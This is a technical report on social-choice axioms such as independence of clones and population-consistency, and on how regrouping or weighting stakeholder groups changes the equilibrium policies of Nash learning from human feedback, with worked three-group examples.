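# How splitting, merging or cloning stakeholder groups changes equilibrium-based preference alignment

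## What does it mean to split, merge or clone a stakeholder group?

Preference alignment trains a language model to behave in line with people's judgements of its outputs. People disagree, so every method has to combine their judgements. The most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a single numerical score to each output and trains the model to score well. A newer family of methods uses game theory, treating the model's behaviour as the equilibrium of a game or the outcome of a bargain between groups. Someone has to decide who the players are. A hospital that wants an assistant acceptable to its staff might enter clinicians as one party, or doctors and nurses as two. Whether this choice changes the assistant's behaviour depends on where the groups appear in the method and how much weight each carries.

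### From judgements to majority margins

Preference alignment learns from comparisons in which an annotator (a person who gives feedback) sees a prompt and two possible responses and picks the better one. The annotators are usually a small sample of the people whom the system will affect and whose preferences would therefore ideally count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) calls this larger group the stakeholder population.

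For a fixed prompt and two responses x and y, P(x over y) is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers x. Developers train a separate preference model to predict annotators' choices instead of asking every annotator about every pair. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best prediction is exactly P(x over y).

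The majority margin of x over y is P(x over y) minus P(y over x). If 65 per cent prefer x and 35 per cent prefer y, the margin is +0.30, and the margin of y over x is −0.30. The margins for all pairs form a matrix with one row and one column per response and zeros down the diagonal.

The example used from here on has three groups and a model that can give three responses, a, b and c. Everyone within a group agrees.

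| Group | Share of the people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | a, b, c |
| 2 | 35% | b, c, a |
| 3 | 25% | c, a, b |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer a to b, which makes 65 per cent. Groups 1 and 2 prefer b to c, 75 per cent. Groups 2 and 3 prefer c to a, 60 per cent. The margins, reading each row against each column, are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| **b** | −0.30 | 0 | +0.50 |
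| **c** | +0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

So a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. Each person's preferences are consistent, and the cycle appears only when they are combined. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Assigning each response a single score cannot reproduce it, because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a. Voting rules that must name one winner resolve the cycle in different ways. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and a majority cycle in which three well-known rules (Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs) each put a different candidate first.

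### The game between two policies

One solution is to let the model randomize among responses. Language models already answer with some randomness, and a model's policy for a prompt is its probability distribution over responses. For example, a policy might choose a with probability 1/2 and b and c with probability 1/4 each, or it might always choose a.

The methods in this report use a Nash equilibrium to choose among policies. A Nash equilibrium gives each player a strategy such that no player could do better by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time at equilibrium, because an opponent could exploit any other mix. The cycle above has the same structure, but with unequal stakes.

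Munos and colleagues built a training method on this idea and named it Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits a slightly earlier paper by Wang and co-authors with first considering the learning problem, but the name and the version for language models come from Munos and colleagues. The game has two players, and both are policies. Each produces a response to the same prompt. The first policy's payoff is the chance that people prefer its response, averaged over the randomness in both policies:

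P(π over π′) = the average of P(y over y′), with y drawn from π and y′ drawn from π′.

The second policy's payoff is one minus that. NLHF looks for the policy π with the highest worst-case payoff over all opponents π′. Because the two payoffs always add up to one, von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies, and two copies of such a policy playing each other are in equilibrium.

In training, the model plays against a version of itself. The Nash-MD variant samples one response from the policy being trained and the other from a mixture of that policy and the initial model, then uses the preference model's comparison of the two as the reward. The game is a method for finding a good policy, and neither individual annotators nor groups of annotators are players in it.

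Voting theory had the same object decades earlier, under the name "maximal lottery". It is a probability distribution over responses whose expected majority margin against every response is zero or more. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace it to Kreweras, credit Fishburn with a systematic treatment, and note that others rediscovered it under different names, including "von Neumann winner". If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on that response. If there is no such response because majority preferences form a cycle, it spreads the probability over several responses.

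For one prompt, a finite list of responses and no further terms in the objective, the NLHF policy is a maximal lottery. The reason takes only a few lines. Suppose for the moment that nobody is ever indifferent between two different responses, and count a response against itself as a half. Draw one response from each of two policies. The expected margin between them is then

P(π over π′) − P(π′ over π) = 2 × P(π over π′) − 1.

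Doubling a number and subtracting one preserves order, so a policy with the best worst-case score on one scale also has the best worst-case score on the other. Any policy scores one half against its own copy, so the best guaranteed score is one half, which is zero on the margin scale. This is the condition in the definition of a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the result still holds when people can be indifferent, if an indifferent person counts as half a vote for each side. The data will show this split on average if indifferent annotators pick at random.

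An experiment with a small language model, Gemma 2 2b, used one prompt about a favourite colour and 2,048 synthetic comparisons drawn from three equally common rankings that form a cycle. A policy trained by a method of the NLHF family gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF policy converged on one arbitrary colour. With one prompt and three possible answers, the experiment is close to a check of the algebra and provides little evidence about open-ended text.

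Deployed versions add a penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium, whereas without the penalty, ties in the margins can leave several maximal lotteries. But that equilibrium is generally not a maximal lottery, because it also depends on the probabilities the reference model assigns to responses.

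### Three ways for stakeholders to enter

In NLHF, then, stakeholders enter as data. Their preferences fill in the payoff table of a game that two policies play. If group g has weight w(g) and its members prefer x to y with frequency P_g(x over y), the table contains the weighted average

P(x over y) = the sum over groups of w(g) × P_g(x over y).

Munos and colleagues do this in an example with three types of people, averaging the types' preferences in proportion to their frequency in the population. The groups affect the game only through these averages, so two ways of dividing people into groups that give the same averages also give the same game.

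Bargaining methods treat stakeholders as parties to an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without agreement. It is a different idea from Nash equilibrium. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) applies it to AI systems that propose a division which several stakeholders can accept or reject. In language-model training, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a separate reward function for each party and then choose one policy for everybody, for instance by maximising the geometric mean of the parties' values. Their parties may be individuals or whole stakeholder groups with many annotators.

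Zhong and colleagues' opening example shows how much the labels can matter. Half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. If we pool the comparisons, every pair splits evenly, so all margins are zero and every policy is a maximal lottery. If we keep the labels and multiply the two groups' values, B gets ½ × ½ = ¼ while A and C each get zero, so B wins among the single responses. A coin toss between A and C would also give each half an expected value of ½, but Zhong and colleagues restrict this part of their analysis to policies that always give the same response to a prompt. The product uses strengths of preference as well as labels, and comparisons pooled across the population contain neither.

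Stakeholders can also be players with actions of their own. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. In the games that required unanimity, a single "no" sent every group to its fallback payoff. Entering a group twice in this setting gives it two votes and two places in the bargaining. Groups also act as players, to a lesser degree, when they choose what preferences to report. Zhong and colleagues assume that they report honestly. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, mention a proposal that clusters people by preference and combines the clusters with a rule meant to be incentive-compatible, meaning that misreporting brings no benefit.

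A method can belong to more than one of these categories. Zhong and colleagues also consider preferences that no reward function can represent, for which they combine the parties' pairwise matrices and look for a von Neumann winner. The parties are labelled, as in a bargain, but they enter the game only as data. The classification depends on a group's role in the mathematics, which the word "party" or "player" in a paper's title doesn't reliably indicate.

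### Splitting, merging, cloning, and the weights

Splitting a stakeholder group means entering it as several groups, merging means entering several groups as one, and cloning means adding an exact or near copy of a group that is already there. None of these has to change anyone's opinion, and splitting and merging also keep the same set of people.

What they do to the outcome depends heavily on a convention that papers often state in a single line. Under head-count weighting each group's weight is its share of the people. Under equal-group weighting each group has the same weight whatever its size. The three-group example looks like this under each, with all weights in per cent:

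| How the groups enter | Head-count weights | Equal-group weights |
|---|---|---|
| Groups 1, 2, 3 | 40, 35, 25 | 33.3 each |
| Group 1 split into two halves | 20 + 20, 35, 25 | 25 + 25, 25, 25 |
| Groups 2 and 3 merged | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |
| Group 1 cloned, the copy bringing as many new people | 28.6 + 28.6, 25, 17.9 | 25 + 25, 25, 25 |

Under head-count weighting, the two halves of group 1 together carry the same 40 per cent that the group carried before the split. Under equal-group weighting, the split raises their combined weight from a third to a half. The equal-group column is identical for the split and the clone because equal-group weighting ignores size. Head-count weighting treats them differently because a clone made of new people enlarges the constituency. If the clone is the same people registered again under another name, a correct head count treats it as a split, but this requires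 somebody to notice that they are the same people.

Choosing a weight for a merged group does not settle how to represent its preferences. Groups 2 and 3 agree that c is better than a but disagree about both other pairs, so the merged group has no single ranking. A developer can keep the mixture of opinions within the group or fit one set of preferences to the whole group, and the two choices produce different results.

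Developers can adopt either convention without choosing it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues define their probabilities by an individual picked uniformly from society, which is head-count weighting. But a real dataset reflects whom the developer recruited. If nurses supply twice as many comparisons as their numbers would justify, the average in the payoff table gives them double weight, even though nobody specified that in the code. On the bargaining side, Zhong and colleagues give their parties equal weight and call this "a modeling and normative choice". They also take the list of parties as given, which is reasonable for learning the parties' preferences from limited data but leaves open who decides which parties are on the list.

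### A duplicated response is a different thing

Voting theory's well-developed literature on clones is about candidates. A clone is an option so similar to another that every voter ranks the two side by side, according to the definition Maura-Rivero and colleagues take from Tideman (1987). Such clones are very common among language model responses. Halpern and colleagues observe that one substantive answer can appear in many paraphrases, with differences in order or length that hardly anyone cares about. Independence of clones requires that adding such a near-identical response not change the outcome for the other responses.

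Duplicating a response changes the margin matrix differently from duplicating a stakeholder. If we add a reworded version of response a, called a′, to the example, the matrix gains a fourth row and a fourth column. The new row repeats a's margins of +0.30 against b and −0.20 against c, and the margin between a and a′ is zero if people are indifferent between the wordings. The nine original entries stay the same.

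Duplicating group 1 while keeping the responses fixed leaves the matrix with three rows and three columns but can change its entries. With three equally weighted groups, the margin of a over b is 2/3 − 1/3, or about +0.33. With the duplicate, there are four equally weighted groups and the margin is 3/4 − 1/4, or +0.50. Maximal lotteries satisfy independence of clones for exact copies of a response, but this does not protect against a group that enters itself twice, because the property covers only changes to the candidates (here, the responses), and duplicating a group changes the voters.

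## What do voting theory's axioms on clones and merged electorates guarantee?

Voting theorists compare rules by checking which requirements, called axioms, each one meets. Some axioms deal with duplicate candidates and others with merged electorates, so they may show whether copying or combining stakeholder groups changes an equilibrium. Under mild conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both the leading axiom on duplicate candidates and the leading axiom on merged electorates. Whether this protects a stakeholder group depends on what each axiom allows to vary.

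A profile R records how many people hold each ranking of the responses, and f(R) is the set of lotteries over responses that a rule f selects for R. This set usually contains one lottery, but ties can produce more.

### Independence of clones

Tideman's *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) presented the axiom as a generalisation of freedom from vote splitting. Vote splitting is a familiar defect of plurality voting, in which each person names one favourite. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the defect with a group choosing where to eat. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52 per cent to 48. If someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters divide evenly between them, each floor gets 26 per cent and the Indian restaurant wins.

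Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, which *Econometrica* published the following year, state the axiom for rules that select lotteries and call it cloning-consistency. Let B be a set of clones, which everyone ranks side by side. Keep one of them, b, delete the others, and call the shorter list A′. R|A′ is the profile with the deleted responses struck out of every ranking. The axiom is then:

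the probabilities that f(R) gives to responses outside B = the probabilities that f(R|A′) gives to them.

Neither the number of clones nor people's preferences among them affects the probability of any other response. Since probabilities add up to one, the clones' combined probability is also unaffected.

Few of the rules that name a winner are independent of clones. Tideman's proposal, ranked pairs, accepts majority verdicts from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It is independent of clones in all but a small domain of cases, and Zavist and Tideman removed those exceptions by adding a particular tie-breaking rule in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (1989). Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that the single transferable vote is the only rule that satisfies an independence-of-clones property among those that repeatedly score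 the candidates and eliminate some of them.

The Borda count fails. It gives a response one point for every person and every rival whom that person ranks below it. Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer a to b and 40 prefer b to a. The scores are 60 and 40, so a wins. Now add a response b′ that everyone ranks just below b:

| Response | Points from the 60 who rank a, b, b′ | Points from the 40 who rank b, b′, a | Total |
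|---|---|---|---|
| a | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| b | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| b′ | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Now b wins, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. Adding b′ gave b 100 extra points but a only 60. The maximal lottery still selects a with probability 1, because the same majority of 60 to 40 prefers a to both b and b′.

This trick needs a copy that is recognisably worse than the original. If n people prefer b to b′, then b scores 40 + n, which exceeds 120 only when n is above 80. Indistinguishable copies can also change a Borda result, but in the opposite direction. In the example with groups of 40, 35 and 25 people, the Borda scores are 105 for a, 110 for b and 85 for c. If we add a copy of b that everyone considers exactly as good, and count indifference as half a point, a scores 170, each version of b scores 160, and c scores 110. b no longer wins because 65 of the 100 people prefer a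 to b, so the copy adds 65 points to a's score but only 50 to b's.

In the same example, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, as in any three-way cycle. The probabilities are 50 per cent for a, 20 per cent for b and 30 per cent for c. After b is copied, a and c keep their probabilities, and the two versions of b share the remaining 20 per cent.

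Borda's failure matters for language models because standard reward learning ranks responses as Borda does. Halpern and colleagues set out this result for an idealised case with unlimited data and a separate, freely chosen score for each response. Reward learning usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the predicted chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate against responses drawn from the comparison data equals its actual rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted rate, the scores order the responses by actual average win rate, which is the Borda score. With groups of 60 and 40 people, equally frequent responses, and a response's comparison with itself counted as a half, adding b′ raises a's rate from 0.55 to 0.57 and b's from 0.45 to 0.63, so b overtakes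 a. A reward model with shared parameters may deviate from this pattern, but nothing in the training objective corrects the pattern.

When people disagree about a pair of responses, many developers keep only the majority verdict. Reward learning then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, a method known as Copeland's rule. The rule keeps a ahead when 60 people prefer a and 40 prefer b, but it isn't independent of clones either. In the three-group cycle, each response wins one contest. If we add a b′ that everyone ranks just below b, a and b each win two contests, while c still wins one and is no longer tied for first.

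### How clones should share their probability

Cloning-consistency leaves the division of probability among the clones open. Laffond, Lainé and Laslier proposed a stronger axiom in 1996, composition-consistency, which fixes the division as well. It treats the choice as having two stages. The rule chooses between the clones as a bloc and everything else, then chooses within the bloc as though the clones were the whole menu:

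f(R) = f(R|A′) × f(R|B),

where the product gives each clone the bloc's probability multiplied by the clone's probability within the bloc. Brandl and colleagues give an example with a bloc of b and b′. If a rule can give a and b half each, and can give b two thirds and b′ one third when these are the only options, then with all three present it must be able to give a one half, b one third and b′ one sixth.

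Random dictatorship, which picks one person uniformly at random and implements that person's favourite, satisfies cloning-consistency because adding clones of b doesn't change how many people rank a first. But it fails composition-consistency, as an example with 60 people shows: 30 rank b, b′, a; 20 rank a, b′, b; and 10 rank a, b, b′. When only a and b are available, random dictatorship gives them half each. When only b and b′ are available, it gives b two thirds and b′ one third, since 40 people prefer b. Composition-consistency therefore requires one half for a, one third for b and one sixth for b′ when all three are available. Random dictatorship instead gives a and b half each and b′ nothing, because nobody ranks b′ first. The 20 people who prefer b′ to b all rank a first, so their preference between the clones has no effect when a is available.

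The maximal lotteries for these 60 people also give b′ zero probability, yet they satisfy the axiom. A majority prefers b to b′, so the maximal lottery over just b and b′ already puts all probability on b. Since a and b tie, any mixture of a and b is maximal for the full menu.

Gibbard (1977) proved that random dictatorship is the only rule that never rewards misreporting and never selects a response when everyone prefers some other one. Maximal lotteries prevent individuals from gaining by misreporting only in some profiles, including all those in which one response beats every other by majority.

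### Merging and copying electorates

Clone axioms vary the responses and keep the people fixed. Population-consistency does the reverse. For any two separate electorates R′ and R″ ranking the same responses,

f(R′) ∩ f(R″) ⊆ f(R′ + R″).

Any lottery that the rule selects for each electorate on its own must be among those it selects for the two combined. The Borda count satisfies this axiom, because the scores of the combined electorate are the sums of the separate scores, and a response that comes top in both also comes top in the sum. Random dictatorship satisfies it as well. Ranked pairs does not, as two small electorates show:

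| Electorate | Rankings |
|---|---|
| First, 13 people | 6 rank a, b, c; 5 rank b, c, a; 2 rank c, a, b |
| Second, 19 people | 7 rank a, c, b; 6 rank c, b, a; 6 rank b, a, c |

In the first electorate, b beats c by 9 votes, a beats b by 3, and c beats a by 1. Ranked pairs skips the smallest majority and elects a. In the second, a beats c by 7, c beats b by 7, and b beats a by 5. Ranked pairs again skips the smallest majority and elects a. But in the merged electorate of 32 people, b beats both a and c by 17 to 15, so ranked pairs elects b.

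Brandl and colleagues motivate both kinds of axiom by considering a central planner who wants to steer the outcome. Population-consistency guards against a planner who strategically partitions the electorate, and composition-consistency guards against one who adds similar variants of an alternative. Under ranked pairs, a planner who favoured alternative a could divide these 32 people into the two districts above and announce that both had chosen a, even though the whole electorate would reject it. Under a population-consistent rule, the whole electorate would also choose any alternative that every district chose.

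Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency. If a lottery's expected margin against every response is at least zero in each of two electorates, merging the electorates adds these margins, so the total is also at least zero and the lottery is maximal for the combined electorate.

Maximal lotteries fail a stronger version, in which the combined electorate must select exactly the lotteries that both electorates select. For example, the 100 people in the three-group example could be merged with 100 people who have exactly the opposite rankings. Reversing every ranking reverses the cycle but keeps the size of each margin, so the second electorate has the same unique maximal lottery of 50, 20 and 30 per cent. In the merged electorate all margins are zero, so every lottery is maximal. Brandl and colleagues note that this can happen only when the combined electorate has several maximal lotteries,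 which is rare, and that an electorate with an odd number of people and strict rankings always has just one.

Homogeneity is the axiom about copying. For every whole number k,

f(kR) = f(R),

where kR contains k copies of every person in R. It requires the outcome to depend on the proportions of people with each ranking and not on the size of the electorate. Maximal lotteries satisfy it because multiplying all vote counts by the same number changes no signs in the expected margins.

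### Why the axioms single out one rule

In their main theorem, Brandl and colleagues prove that a rule satisfies population-consistency and composition-consistency if and only if it selects exactly the maximal lotteries. A second version of the theorem replaces composition-consistency with cloning-consistency and adds Condorcet-consistency, which requires the rule to choose a response that beats every other by majority. Random dictatorship also fails Condorcet-consistency, since it gives some probability to every response that anyone ranks first.

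The theorem depends on population-consistency, as a variant of maximal lotteries shows. The variant cubes every majority margin before solving the game. It still satisfies composition-consistency, because clones still have identical margins against outsiders, but it fails population-consistency, because the cube of a sum is not the sum of the cubes. In the three-group example, cubing changes the probabilities from 50, 20 and 30 per cent to about 78, 5 and 17 per cent.

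The theorem also assumes that the set of selected lotteries contains every mixture of its members, that it varies continuously with the profile in a technical sense, that a unanimous preference between two options prevails, and that multiple selections are exceptional. This last assumption, decisiveness, is central to the proof. Brandl and colleagues show that if a rule satisfied both axioms but selected a non-maximal lottery for some profile, it would select an even mixture of the same two or more responses across a whole region of profiles. Part of this region lies close to the profile in which all rankings are equally common, where the two axioms require the rule to select any response that beats all others by majority. The rule would therefore select both the mixture and the majority winner at every profile in some neighbourhood, which violates decisiveness.

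Brandl and colleagues prove that, without lotteries, no decisive rule for selecting a set of winning responses satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency, even if the latter is weakened to cloning-consistency. The historical dispute between Borda and Condorcet reflects this conflict. Scoring rules such as Borda's handle merged electorates well but clones badly, whereas ranked pairs is independent of clones but can reverse the verdict two electorates share when they are merged. The result requires decisiveness because a rule that returns every response except those that everybody ranks below some other response satisfies both axioms, though it often returns nearly the whole list.

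The 2015 paper describes electorates by the fraction of people with each ranking, which builds homogeneity into the framework. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the impossibility and both characterisations to finite electorates. It states homogeneity as a separate condition, weakens the continuity condition, and replaces decisiveness with resolvability, which requires that some single additional voter could break any given tie. Whether the main theorem still needs homogeneity is an open question.

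The theorem assumes infinitely many possible responses, but a model with a cap on answer length has only finitely many. Brandl and Brandt report that in the finite case, other rules can satisfy both axioms while selecting somewhat more or fewer lotteries. The practical difference is probably small, since they add that whatever such a rule selects must still be approximately maximal. The KL penalty in deployed versions of NLHF is a larger departure from the theorem.

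### What this buys for stakeholder groups

Population-consistency is the axiom closest to merging groups, but it applies only where the electorates already select a common lottery. For the electorate of 13 people above, the maximal lottery gives a, b and c the probabilities 9/13, 1/13 and 3/13, and for the electorate of 19 it gives 7/19, 7/19 and 5/19. The combined electorate selects b with certainty, although b was the least likely response in the first electorate. This does not violate the axiom, because the two electorates have no lottery in common. The groups of 40, 35 and 25 people differ even more, because each group alone would select its own favourite with certainty. Developers turn to aggregation methods largely because groups disagree, so the axiom's condition will often fail in the cases that interest them.

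In the version with fractions, a lottery that both electorates would select on their own is also among those selected for the merged electorate, however the two are weighted. For example, if doctors and nurses would each select a certain policy, it stays among those selected for the two together whether a developer weights them equally or by head count. This guarantee no longer applies once patients with different preferences join, because the outcome then depends on the combined weight of doctors and nurses relative to patients.

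Homogeneity applies only when everyone is copied, not just one group. If groups of 40, 35 and 25 people become groups of 80, 70 and 50, the maximal lottery stays at 50, 20 and 30 per cent. If only the first group doubles, 80 of 140 people rank a first, so a beats both other responses by majority and the maximal lottery puts all its probability on a. This change is correct if groups are weighted by head count, unless the 40 newcomers are the original members registered again.

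An additional axiom under which copies never count would contradict the background conditions. Suppose one person prefers x to y, another prefers y to x, and the rule's choice for the pair stays the same however many copies of either person join. This choice must be a single lottery, because resolvability lets one extra voter break any tie, and with two options an extra voter can only be a copy of one of these two people. By continuity, if adding endless copies of the first person leaves the choice at one lottery, that lottery must also be among those selected for the first person alone. The same holds for the second person. But unanimity requires the rule to select only x for the first person and only y for the second, so no lottery can meet both requirements. Brandl and Brandt describe the idea behind continuity as letting overwhelmingly large groups decide the outcome, with tiny groups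 able only to break ties, so if a rule is built on this idea, its choice must be able to change when a group multiplies.

Clone axioms also guarantee nothing about duplicated participants, because they concern cloned responses. The established concept for that case is false-name-proofness, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as the property that nobody can benefit from taking part several times under different accounts. This is a separate requirement, and neither characterisation of maximal lotteries includes it.

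Relabelling groups has no effect if the people, rankings and weights stay the same, because a profile contains no group names. This holds without any of these axioms. Group labels can change the outcome if they affect the weights, or if the developer fits one set of preferences to a merged group whose members disagree, because both change R.

### Cloned actions and cloned players

Similar axioms characterise Nash equilibrium itself, which might suggest that they apply to any game, including one with stakeholder groups as players. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, consider methods that assign a non-empty set of strategy combinations to every finite game with a given number of players. They prove that Nash equilibrium is the only one that satisfies three axioms:

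- Consequentialism: two actions of a player are clones if they always give the same payoffs to everybody. The player can shift probability between them freely, and deleting one affects neither the probabilities of the player's other actions nor the other players' strategies.
- Consistency: a strategy combination that the players would use in each of two games is also one they would use if a coin toss decided between the games after they had chosen.
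- Rationality: an action that is better than all of a player's other actions, whatever the others do, gets some probability.

If a method only nearly satisfies suitable versions of the axioms, every outcome it selects is still an approximate Nash equilibrium. This remains true within the class of two-player zero-sum games, which includes the NLHF game.

Consistency closely resembles population-consistency, because merging two electorates averages their margin matrices just as a coin toss averages two games. Consequentialism resembles cloning-consistency, but Brandl and Brandt (2026) explain that the match is inexact in both directions. Cloned responses have identical margins against every other response, but people can still prefer one clone to another. In the Borda example, b and b′ each lose to a by 0.20, yet everyone prefers b to b′. As actions in the game between two policies, b and b′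 therefore have different payoffs, and moving probability from b to b′ makes the policy worse. Conversely, if one person ranks x, z, y and another ranks y, z, x, all margins are zero, so x and y are equivalent actions. They are not clones, because z is between them in both rankings.

Consequentialism also permits any division of probability among cloned actions, whereas composition-consistency prescribes how cloned responses share it. The Nash theorem concerns methods that work for all games, but majority margins produce only symmetric zero-sum games, so the theorem's uniqueness result does not carry over to them. Brandl and Brandt conclude that the characterisation of maximal lotteries by cloning-consistency is logically independent of the characterisation of Nash equilibrium, even though every maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy.

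*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) extends the approach to correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended action and maximises expected payoff by following it. The paper shows that, among solution concepts that always give an answer, vary continuously with the game, and count any mixture of two solutions as a solution, only correlated equilibrium satisfies consistency, consequentialism and rationality. Nash equilibrium is excluded because a mixture of two Nash equilibria need not be a Nash equilibrium.

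The 2023 theorem applies only to a fixed number of players, which is the important restriction for stakeholder groups. An older characterisation by Norde and co-authors (1996) lets the number vary. As Brandl and Brandt describe it, its condition is that if some players leave but their strategies stay in force, the remaining players' strategies must still form a solution. This condition doesn't cover duplicates either. When a second representative of the nurses joins a negotiation, they bring new actions and payoffs, and possibly a second veto. When they leave, any veto they held goes too, so their strategy does not stay in force as the condition assumes.

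## When does Nash learning from human feedback depend on how people are grouped?

In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), regrouping the same people can change the policy only if it changes how much weight each person gets. When it does, the policy may change slightly, completely or not at all, and a group that gains weight does not always benefit.

### Regrouping the same people

Suppose N people take part and each counts equally. Divide them into groups and let n(g) be the size of group g, so that its head-count weight w(g) is n(g)/N. The frequency P_g(x over y) is the number of members who prefer x, divided by n(g). Multiplying the two cancels the group's size:

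w(g) × P_g(x over y) = (number of members of g who prefer x) / N.

Everyone belongs to exactly one group, so adding these terms over all groups counts each person who prefers x exactly once. The total is the share of all N people who prefer x, however they are grouped. This holds for every pair of responses, so regrouping people changes neither the payoff table nor the equilibria.

The argument does not rely on any property of equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the alignment methods in their survey, including standard reward learning, take only these population-wide frequencies as input, so grouping does not affect those methods either. Adding a KL penalty does not change this, because the reference model contains no group labels.

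The proof requires P_g to be the true average of the members' preferences, which fails if a developer fits a simpler summary to each group. It also requires each group's weight to equal the total weight of its members. Equal-group weighting violates this second condition. With groups of 40, 35 and 25 people and a third of the weight each, a member of group 3 has 1/75 of the total weight and a member of group 1 has 1/120, so the member of group 3 counts 1.6 times as much. If group 3 enters as two groups, its 25 members share half the weight and the 40 members of group 1 share a quarter. The ratio rises to 3.2, even though the people and their preferences are the same.

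### Solving the three-group example

In the running example, group 1 ranks a, b, c; group 2 ranks b, c, a; and group 3 ranks c, a, b. Call their weights w1, w2 and w3. Only group 2 prefers b to a, so the margin of a over b is (1 − w2) − w2, or 1 − 2w2. In the same way, the margin of b over c is 1 − 2w3 and the margin of c over a is 1 − 2w1. While every weight is below one half, all three margins are positive and the majorities form a cycle, so each response's probability is again proportional to the margin between the other two. These margins add up to 3 − 2 = 1, so they need no rescaling:

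p(a) = 1 − 2w3, p(b) = 1 − 2w1, p(c) = 1 − 2w2.

At the true shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, this gives the familiar 50, 20 and 30 per cent.

Each response's probability depends on the weight of the group that ranks it second. Extra weight for group 3 therefore lowers the probability of a, its second choice. The lost probability goes to b, group 3's last choice, and c, its first choice.

The next table shows what happens when the groups enter differently. The figures are percentages and illustrate the mechanism rather than describe any real population. In the last row, the merged group keeps the mix of opinions among its 35 and 25 members.

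| How the groups enter | Weight of groups 1, 2, 3 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any division, head-count weights | 40, 35, 25 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Three groups, equal weights | 33.3 each | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Group 3 as two groups, equal weights | 25, 25, 50 | 0 | 0 to 50 | 50 to 100 |
| Group 3 as three groups, equal weights | 20, 20, 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Groups 2 and 3 as one group, equal weights | 50, 29.2, 20.8 | 58.3 to 100 | 0 | 0 to 41.7 |

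When group 3 enters as two groups, it has half the total weight, so b and c tie. Answer a beats b by a margin of 0.50 and loses to c by the same margin. A policy that always answered c would beat any policy that sometimes answered a, so a gets no probability. A policy that always answered a would beat any policy that gave b more probability than c, so c must be at least as likely as b. Every lottery that meets these two conditions is maximal, so c can have any probability from one half to one.

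When group 3 enters as three groups, c is certain, even though 75 of the 100 people prefer b to c.

Merging groups 2 and 3 under equal-group weighting cuts their combined weight from two thirds to one half. Group 2 clearly loses, because its favourite disappears and its worst response gets at least 58.3 per cent. The effect on group 3 is less clear, because its worst response also disappears but the tie means its favourite could get either 41.7 per cent or nothing.

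### The jump at a majority

Entering group 3 three times has such a large effect because it gives the group more than half of the total weight. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that in the simplest case, with only two responses, NLHF always gives the one that more than half of the people prefer, even if the majority is slight.

With longer lists of responses, one that beats every other by majority still gets all the probability. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when there is no such response and no two responses tie, NLHF without a penalty always spreads the probability over at least three responses. If a group has more than half of the weight and its members share a favourite, that favourite always wins by majority.

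With three responses, the policy changes gradually up to the threshold and then jumps. Suppose groups 1 and 2 have equal weight and group 3 grows. The formulas then give b and c a probability of w3 each, leaving 1 − 2w3 for a. When group 3 has 49 per cent of the weight, a has a probability of 2 per cent, and b and c have 49 per cent each. When group 3 has 51 per cent, the policy always chooses c, and the probability of b, group 3's worst response, has fallen from 49 per cent to zero.

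b still has a probability of 49 per cent, even though its majority over c has almost vanished. Because b still beats c by 51 to 49, a policy that always answered c would lose to one that always answered b. Including a little a protects against this, because a beats b easily. But c also beats a easily, and only b beats c. Since b beats c by so little, it takes a lot of b to make up for even a little a. Once group 3 passes 50 per cent, nothing beats c, so a policy can always answer c without losing to another.

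Near the threshold, very different policies can perform almost equally well. At 49 per cent, a policy that always answers c loses only to b, by a margin of 0.02. A training run that comes within 0.02 of the best guaranteed margin could therefore give c half of the time or all of the time. The threshold is probably much less sharp in practice than in the exact solution.

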